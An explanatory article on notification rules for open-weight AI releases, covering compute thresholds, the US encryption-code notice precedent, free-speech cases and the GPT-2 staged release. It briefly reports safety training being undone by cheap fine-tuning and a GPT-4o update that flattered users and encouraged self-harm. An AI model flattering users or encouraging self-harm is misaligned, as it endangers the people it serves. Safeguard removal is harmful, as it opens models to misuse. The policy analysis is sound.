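# Notification Rules for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models with High-Risk Capabilities

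## Open weights, high-risk capabilities and the kinds of notice

Notification rules for open-weight AI models require a developer to tell a government or the public about a powerful model that it publishes, or is about to publish, as a file anyone can download. The European Union and California already have such laws, although both also cover models that stay on their developers' servers. Elsewhere there are bills and voluntary arrangements. The schemes differ over which models they cover, who receives the information and when, and whether the developer has to wait before releasing the model. Much of the disagreement stems from the technical question of what a developer gives away by publishing a model.

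### What a developer publishes

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are a very long list of numbers that determine what output the model produces from an input, such as a typed question. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little over a vast number of examples. For a language model, the examples are text split into short units called tokens, which may number in the trillions.

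Many companies keep their models' weights private. As the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models, people then use the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the company's servers, which receive each request and return the model's answer. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it.

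An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for public download, with or without the code and data behind it. An open-source model is an open-weight model under a copyright licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. People often say "open-source" when they mean "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access, from models closed to all outsiders, through chatbots and APIs, to weights alone, and finally to weights, code and data without restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models are in the middle of that range. Most specialists do not regard them as open source, because their licences are restrictive and Meta has released the code for running them but not for training them.

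The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they belong to the most capable class. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer loses this exemption if, for example, the licence allows only research use or requires a separate agreement from anyone with very many users. The weights matter more than the licence for assessing danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

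### What changes once the file is out

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads grew to more than three million a month. OpenAI could not roll back that model in the same way, because the people who downloaded it control their own copies.

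Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could be asked to remove it. A developer can post a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that a malicious user has every reason to keep the faulty one.

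Safeguards do not hold well either. Developers often place filters around a model to block dangerous questions and answers, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filters off. Developers also train the model itself to refuse, but further training, or fine-tuning, can undo this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples may be enough. This takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download and run directly.

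The developer also can no longer monitor users. A company that hosts its model can watch for odd activity, limit requests, close accounts, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that a download removes all of them for that copy. Some control may remain over the largest models, but not small ones, because the largest need data-centre hardware, which many users will rent from a commercial provider. The NTIA thought that a model's size and heavy use affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

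People value open weights for these same properties. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five, taken from earlier work: broader access, easier customisation, local use, and no means of withdrawing or monitoring the model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines benefits from local use and may well see the lack of monitoring as a benefit too. The stakes have also risen as the models have improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

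### Which capabilities count as high-risk

A high-risk capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" more exactly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, it is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be involved by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

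The EU has a similar list in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers of the most capable models who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. California's definition also includes weapons and cyberattacks, but has no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

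A model can be dangerous in this sense but add little risk if the same help is already easy to find. The risk a release adds beyond existing models, the internet and other tools is usually called marginal risk. California's definition applies a narrow version of this idea by excluding information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook but not information found only through a rival's open-weight model. The NTIA's test is broader and compares a planned release with closed models and with open weights already in circulation.

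Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a hosted one. They reason that the relevant measure is how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it, which tests of the model as released may not show.

### Why regulators count computation

Testing for such abilities requires an existing model and skilled testers. Regulators who want to know early which developers have duties need a simpler measure, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. The reasons appear in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology, when reviewing the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for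 GPAI Models* describes a similar choice by the European Commission, which preferred a single threshold that developers can estimate over a list of tasks or capabilities.

The unit is the single arithmetical operation, usually a floating-point operation or FLOP. For a standard language model the customary estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. Each token passes forward through the model, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and then the training program works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, at a cost of about four more.

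Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This agrees with the figure that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The Llama model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of California's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold with a model of the same size. *UberWeb*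 (2026) estimates 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama but is still below both thresholds.

The count is easy to calculate but crude. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N is then the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need only 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, less than half of the European threshold. The count can also understate the computation behind a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, because the Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the stronger model's own training. Özcan and colleagues consider size an imperfect but somewhat useful proxy for capability and risk. European law treats computation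 in roughly the same way. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it does not belong in the top class, and the Commission may place a model in that class even if it falls below the threshold.

### From notice to licence

Rules may place very different obligations on the developers of the models they cover. These obligations are listed below, roughly in order of how much each constrains a release.

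- A notice is a message telling an authority that a model exists or that its release is coming. It does not by itself require permission. Example: a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks.
- Public disclosure means publishing information about the model for everyone. Example: a developer covered by SB 53 must post a transparency report on its website when it releases a new model.
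- In a pre-release review, a government or outside body tests the model before release. Example: the Chinese company Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, as Tse and colleagues recount. No law is cited as the reason; Z.AI referred to dual-use risks.
- A standstill period is a fixed time after notice during which the developer may not yet release. Example: under a thirty-day standstill, a developer who gave notice on 1 March could not post the weights before 31 March.
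- A licence, in this sense, is official permission without which release is unlawful, and has nothing to do with the copyright licence on an open-source model. Example: a regulator would have to approve the weights before anyone could post them. Seger and colleagues name licensing requirements among the tools that governments might need.

A legislature can combine these requirements. A notice alone informs an authority, but only a standstill or a licence guarantees it time to act before release. Notice alone is often tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can still restrict the service a week after launch. For open weights, a week after release is too late because others may already have downloaded copies.

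The timing of the notice therefore matters. The European duty begins when the model reaches the computation threshold, or when it becomes known that it will, which can happen long before release. A training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. California's transparency report is due at or before release, so a developer may lawfully post the report and the weights together, in which case readers would learn of any serious weakness only once the weights were already public.

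Notice after release is usually an incident report, sent to an authority after a serious safety failure or harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report can still help others defend themselves by fixing software or screening synthetic DNA orders more strictly. But developers can only report incidents they discover, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what a stranger did with a copy.

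Supporters of notice want an authority to learn of a dangerous model early enough to test it, ask for changes or prepare for its release. Seger and colleagues doubt that all developers will voluntarily assess their models carefully, and want governments to oversee open releases when the stakes are high enough. Opponents first want evidence that open release adds to the risk already posed by closed models and search engines, and they want small developers and researchers to remain free to publish. In comments to the NTIA, GitHub said the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and the software company Databricks said open weights should be allowed even for frontier models. Both were writing about restrictions, which burden developers more than notice does, and a developer could accept a duty to notify an authority without accepting a duty to get its permission. Opponents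 may reply that an office that receives notices can later gain the power to block releases.

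## 1990s to 2021: the notice rule for published encryption code

For 21 years, people in the United States who published encryption source code online had to email the government to say where it was. The rule is a useful precedent for open-weight models because it dealt with files that anyone could copy, which made them impossible to recall. It replaced a licence requirement, and the Commerce Department dropped most of the rule in 2021.

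### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Programmers write it as source code, which trained people can read, and another program turns this into object code, which a computer can run. In the early 1990s the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) recounts that he described the method in an academic paper, two short computer programs and a set of instructions in English, and asked whether he needed a licence to publish them. The State Department replied that he needed one for all three. In June 1995, after Bernstein sued, the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence. The code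 filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything, because Bernstein had left out a necessary component.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration issued new regulations in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters still needed a licence. Putting code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, although printing the same code in a book did not. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The government was worried about losing its ability to eavesdrop. A State Department official told a court that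 the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide their communications.

### What the January 2000 rule required

The White House announced a looser policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Suppose a programmer in Ohio wanted to post a free encryption library in March 2000.

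She first had to check that the code qualified. It had to be publicly available, and she could not require a fee or royalty from people who sold products made with it. Ordinary copyright did not disqualify it. (Code that did carry such a royalty needed the same notice, under a separate provision with more reporting.)

By the time she posted the code, she had to email or write to the Bureau with either its web address or a copy of it. She also had to send a copy of this notice to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland. A later version of the rule lists the coordinator's email address at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The Bureau estimated that this would take her five minutes.

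The programmer could then publish without waiting for a reply, because the rule released such code "without review". The two agencies could read the code, but the rule gave them no procedure for stopping its release. People who later used the code sent no notice of their own. She still could not knowingly send it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, but posting it where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

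The rule required notice but no waiting period. Only people who sent the notice were exempt from licensing, so a programmer who skipped the email still needed a licence.

Companies whose encryption code was not public had to send the Bureau of Export Administration a description of their products' algorithms and key lengths. They could export to non-government customers 30 days after the Bureau received a complete request, unless it told them otherwise. A follow-up rule that October removed this wait for some destinations. The rules were lightest for published code, which nobody could recall, whereas people worried about open-weight models usually want closer scrutiny of whatever cannot be withdrawn. The Bureau said the lighter treatment was partly meant to take account of the open-source approach to developing software.

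### Why Commerce dropped most of the notices

Mondaq's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass Market Encryption Items* explains that by 2021 public encryption code had come to fall outside the export regulations altogether only if the email was sent. On 29 March that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) removed this condition for most public source code, along with a similar notice requirement for test versions of encryption software. The Bureau, the old export bureau renamed, expected notices about public encryption software to fall by 80 per cent.

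The remaining notices concern "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that do not follow published standards. Someone who publishes such code must still email the Bureau and the NSA a link or a copy. Those who send a copy must send another whenever the cryptographic functions change, while those who send a link need to write again only when the code moves. The Bureau did not explain why it kept this requirement, but the likely reason is that the NSA learns little from a standard cipher and may find an unfamiliar one worth studying.

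Commerce said the repeal was meant to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy aims. It did not say how many notices it had received or describe any use either agency had made of them. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that notices are useless, though it does show that Commerce thought it could manage without most of them. The law firm Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) described the changes as well received.

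The government first required a licence for encryption code, then only a notice, and then, for most code, nothing. Opponents of AI notices fear the opposite, that a notice rule will grow into a power to block releases. Encryption is only one case, however, and its notice replaced a stricter rule. A notice for open-weight models would usually be a new duty on developers who had been free to publish.

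### Bernstein and Junger

Under American law, a requirement to get official permission before publishing is a prior restraint, and courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour.

Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first concluded that cryptographers' source code was expression because they use it much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. The government objected that code also controls a computer. Fletcher replied that this function does not by itself remove constitutional protection. If it did, the government could censor spoken commands once computers could carry them out.

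She then turned to the licence. The test that officials applied, national security and foreign policy interests, was in her view "little better than no constraint at all". She also measured the system against three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court decision of 1965:

- any restraint must last only for a specified, brief period;
- the applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court;
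- the censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.

The export rules failed the first requirement because neither the President nor the internal appeals process had a firm deadline, and the second because they ruled out court review. Fletcher noted that judges disagreed about whether the third applies to every licensing scheme, but did not need to settle the question.

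Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and will never read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point about function. Fletcher called the holding narrow. She did not treat all software as expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code.

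On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced its new policy, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the internet (Fromer, 2001, *Constitutional Law*). The government let him export his textbook without a licence but required one for the programs. The trial judge ruled against him, finding that people export encryption code overwhelmingly to transfer a function, not to communicate ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. The appeals judges found the question difficult because source code is both expressive and functional, but they held that the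 First Amendment protects it. They sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the January 2000 rule.

*Junger* is the stronger authority that source code is speech, because the court never withdrew that opinion, but only the *Bernstein* panel decided whether the old licence requirement was lawful. Neither appeals court ruled on whether the government could require a notice.

### Are model weights speech?

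Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas training sets the weights, and nobody can find an argument or a method by reading 405 billion numbers. Weights are therefore closer to object code, which Fletcher did not rule on. Nelson's point about function also applies more strongly to weights, because nearly everyone who downloads a model wants to run it.

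Some of Fletcher's reasoning carries over to model weights. She valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the result, and researchers publish weights so that others can examine and test a model. She also held that source code can be expressive even though it has a function. A release usually includes a technical paper and some source code, which have a much better claim to protection than the weights.

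Legal writers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying that object code is speech, although the panel expressly left that question open. In 2024, critics of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models, argued that weights are like code and that the bill would unlawfully hinder their distribution. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called this objection "quite weak", a point its writers agreed on despite disagreeing about the bill. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

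Vagle's position makes sense for a legislature, which has to write the law before any court answers the question. *Bernstein* indicates what protections that law would need. An office that licensed open-weight releases would need a short, fixed deadline, after which the developer could publish if the office had not acted. It would also need narrow criteria, such as California's definition of catastrophic risk, whose figures for deaths and property damage give an official much less latitude than "national security" does. A developer who was refused a license would need quick access to a court, where, in the safest design, the government would have to prove the danger.

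Mark and Scher expect a licence with proper procedures to survive even if weights count as speech. They see administrative law as the bigger obstacle, since Congress would have to pass a new statute and agencies may work too slowly to keep up with AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

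A notice rule avoids most of these problems. Under the 2000 rule, no official decided whether the programmer could publish, so there was no discretion to abuse and no delay for a court to review. A notice rule still compels people to tell the government something, which can raise its own free-speech objection. That objection is slight when the notice is just a web address, but stronger when a law demands a long report with the developer's opinions about risk. Adding a standstill brings back a temporary restraint on publication. A standstill with a firm limit of thirty days would fit the first *Freedman* safeguard, but one that the agency could keep extending would have the same flaw as the open-ended referral to the President.

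### How far the comparison goes

The encryption rule shows that a government can require notice of files posted publicly online without controlling who downloads them. Only the person who published the code had to give notice, and the rule cost very little. These features would suit a basic register of open-weight releases.

The encryption rule is a much weaker model for preventing harm. People published encryption code largely to protect its users, and Fletcher observed that it might let people recover some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication. The government worried that it would be unable to read certain messages. Open weights can protect privacy too, but the AI proposals concern models that could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

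The timing also suited encryption code better than it would suit AI models. An NSA analyst who received a new cipher on the day of publication could still study it, and would have lost little by not seeing it sooner. The notice triggered no safety test and did not need to. Officials cannot tell from a link what an AI model can do. Someone has to test it, which takes time. An email "by the time of export" would therefore give the authorities a record of dangerous open-weight models but almost no chance to act before their release.

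Later versions are also a problem. Under the 2000 rule, people who reused published code sent no notice, which mattered little when the agencies mainly wanted to know what code was in circulation. A derivative model, made by altering or further training a published one, may be more dangerous than the original. A notice rule limited to first releases would miss such models, but extending it to every altered copy would require notices from thousands of hobbyists.

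The Commerce Department returned to export law for AI in 2025, when it placed controls on some model weights. It abandoned the controls within months, and in 2026 the federal government turned to voluntary review. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

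## 2019 to 2024: staged release and the dispute over open models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote realistic paragraphs, but held back the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. No law required OpenAI to delay the release or to tell anyone what it had built.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, followed by a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. Llama 3.1 405B is about 270 times as large as the full GPT-2 model.

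According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its staged release of GPT-2, the gaps between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI and its partners studied whether readers believed the generated text, whether anyone was misusing the published versions, whether software could detect the output, and what biases it had. Researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin could study the full model before its public release.

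The Cornell researchers found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped to select the GPT-2 articles. In a later survey, readers scored the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, and showed that extremists could do the same.

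OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. A detector that misclassified 5 per cent of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine articles, compared with 1,000 at 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI found some talk of spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

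By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November larger language models were in circulation. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need such examples when the stakes were higher. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, Grover, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

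OpenAI had in effect imposed a standstill on itself. It said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plans. But it chose the tests, judged the results and could have released the model at any time. When it tried to discuss unreleased models with other developers, it was often unclear whom to contact. A notice rule solves that problem by naming a recipient, as the encryption rule did.

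### From company choice to public policy

Staged release works only while the developer controls the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, whereas serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

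A more consequential leak followed in March 2023. Meta had shared the weights of its first LLaMA model earlier that year with researchers who applied for access, but the weights leaked and anyone could soon download a copy through file-sharing networks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite the episode as evidence that limits on access to a model's weights are hard to enforce. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

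By early 2024 several governments had begun to address open models. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on them, which led to the NTIA's study. The EU had agreed to exempt them from part of the AI Act, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had made them a priority. LLaMA contributed to this attention, as did rapidly growing interest in AI. It showed that a powerful model could become public even when its developer had decided to restrict it, so company policy alone could not determine which models became public.

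### The case for control

In September 2023, Seger and her co-authors argued for control over model releases. They accepted that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and that current models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They worried that models they expected soon might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

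Seger and colleagues based much of their case on the claim that publishing such models would help attackers more than defenders. Experience with ordinary software suggests the opposite, since outsiders find flaws in published code, someone writes a fix, and users install it. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI models because finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, the fixes are uncertain, and users need not install them. Besides stripping the safeguards, attackers can add new abilities by fine-tuning and search the weights for weaknesses they would not otherwise have found.

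They made five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first.
2. Developers should base the decision on a rigorous risk assessment, which should cover what others could turn the model into.
3. Developers should consider alternatives, such as staged release, or access for researchers and auditors without a public download.
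4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on when it is safe to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability, licences or fines.

The words "at least at first" make the first recommendation milder than a ban. Seger and colleagues thought some models could become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. None of the five recommendations is a notice rule, but the last would be hard to apply without one, because a government cannot oversee a release it has not heard about.

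### The case for openness and the marginal-risk test

In February 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani's 25-member group, which included academics and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, set out the benefits of open models. These included privacy, easier customisation, outside scrutiny and letting more people decide what a model may say. The group qualified most of these points. Developers of open models usually lack the user feedback that helps improve hosted models, and outsiders cannot trace a bias to its source without the training data, which developers often keep private. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) adds lower costs for public bodies and less dependence on a single supplier to the list of benefits.

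On the risks, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test with six steps, adapted from computer security. They applied it to two threats, as follows.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for weaknesses to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already produced such images |
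| 3. Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases; users can tune a model to depict a specific person |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risk | Defenders can use the models too | Hard to stop models that run on a laptop; easier to act against versions tuned for this purpose |
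| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing the models already released |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so the test does not always favour openness. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk.

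For biological weapons, they cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Those results and the verdict on software flaws apply to the models of that time. The assumption most likely to fail, given in the sixth step, is that better models will not upset the balance between attack and defence. Tests in 2025 and 2026 measured much stronger open-weight models.

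### When each release adds only a little

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, because blocking an eleventh model protects almost nobody if ten equally capable ones are already available for download. The measure becomes a problem when every developer applies it and models overall keep improving.

Suppose an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time without AI. Ten open models are then released in turn, each raising the success rate by another percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after the tenth release the attack succeeds 11 per cent of the time. GPT-2's credibility scores rose in a similar way, by only 0.19 points in the last step but by 0.84 over the last two.

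In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before publishing it in 2025, to see how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, open or closed, and released it. Özcan and her co-authors call this standard a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and the next developer could use all of these models as its baseline.

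One remedy would be to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had on a certain date. Regulators would then see the total increase, though they would still have to decide how much of it any one developer should answer for. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

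### What restriction costs

Anyone arguing for control must also weigh the drawbacks of closing a model. Some research is impossible on hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of scientists who used an unfiltered model to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech that most hosted models would suppress. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Seger and colleagues propose giving researchers special access, but someone would then have to decide who qualifies.

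Withholding weights also hurts competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A small company that builds on published weights avoids that cost. Kapoor and colleagues doubted, however, that open models would do much to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply most chips.

The argument about access is strongest outside rich countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count showing that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and that 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips used for AI. A government elsewhere can download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Hosted models have become much cheaper, and Gomes concedes that this helps, but a country that relies on them still sends its data to a foreign company.

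Gomes also argues that restriction can make people less safe by driving them to suppliers nobody oversees. The evidence for this is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both figures show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns open weights or shows how much misuse there would have been without the restrictions.

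Gomes also points out that closing the weights does not make a model's safeguards secure. Researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The cost of breaking safeguards is therefore a poor reason to prefer closed models. A better reason is that OpenAI can still change or shut down its fine-tuning service.

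Gomes would put the controls in AI chips instead. The chips would keep a signed record of every large training run, which would work much like an automatic notice without relying on the developer's honesty. They would also have to check in regularly with an overseeing authority. But existing chips would stay outside the system for years, and small models run on ordinary computers. Another rule would tie the most capable models to approved hardware so that nobody could copy them without permission. Developers probably could not publish such models for anyone to download, so for these models the proposal seems closer to a restriction than Gomes suggests.

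A notice rule alone would take away little of what open models offer researchers, companies and poorer countries, but a standstill would delay those benefits and a refusal would remove them. Whether a delay is worth it depends largely on how much risk open models add. Casper and colleagues still considered the amount of added risk unclear in 2026.

### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the more convincingly developers can show that a model is safe, the more openly they may release it. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the model's weights. Özcan and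 colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as biology. At present each developer sets its own. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores do not show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. There was no common standard for comparing the two models.

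Models in the tier for vetted researchers could leak, as LLaMA's weights did after Meta released them under much the same arrangement. A leak of medical data is also permanent, but anyone with suitable hardware can use a leaked model. Sandboxes are safer in this respect because the weights stay with the host. The scheme would also need some form of notice before release, so that an outside body could check which tier a model belonged in before it was available to download.

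### Who reports, and to whom

Both sides of the dispute need better information about what new models can do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report and who should receive it. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of training runs, including planned ones. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive reports on test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safety measures. Developers would receive other developers' reports only if they contributed their own.

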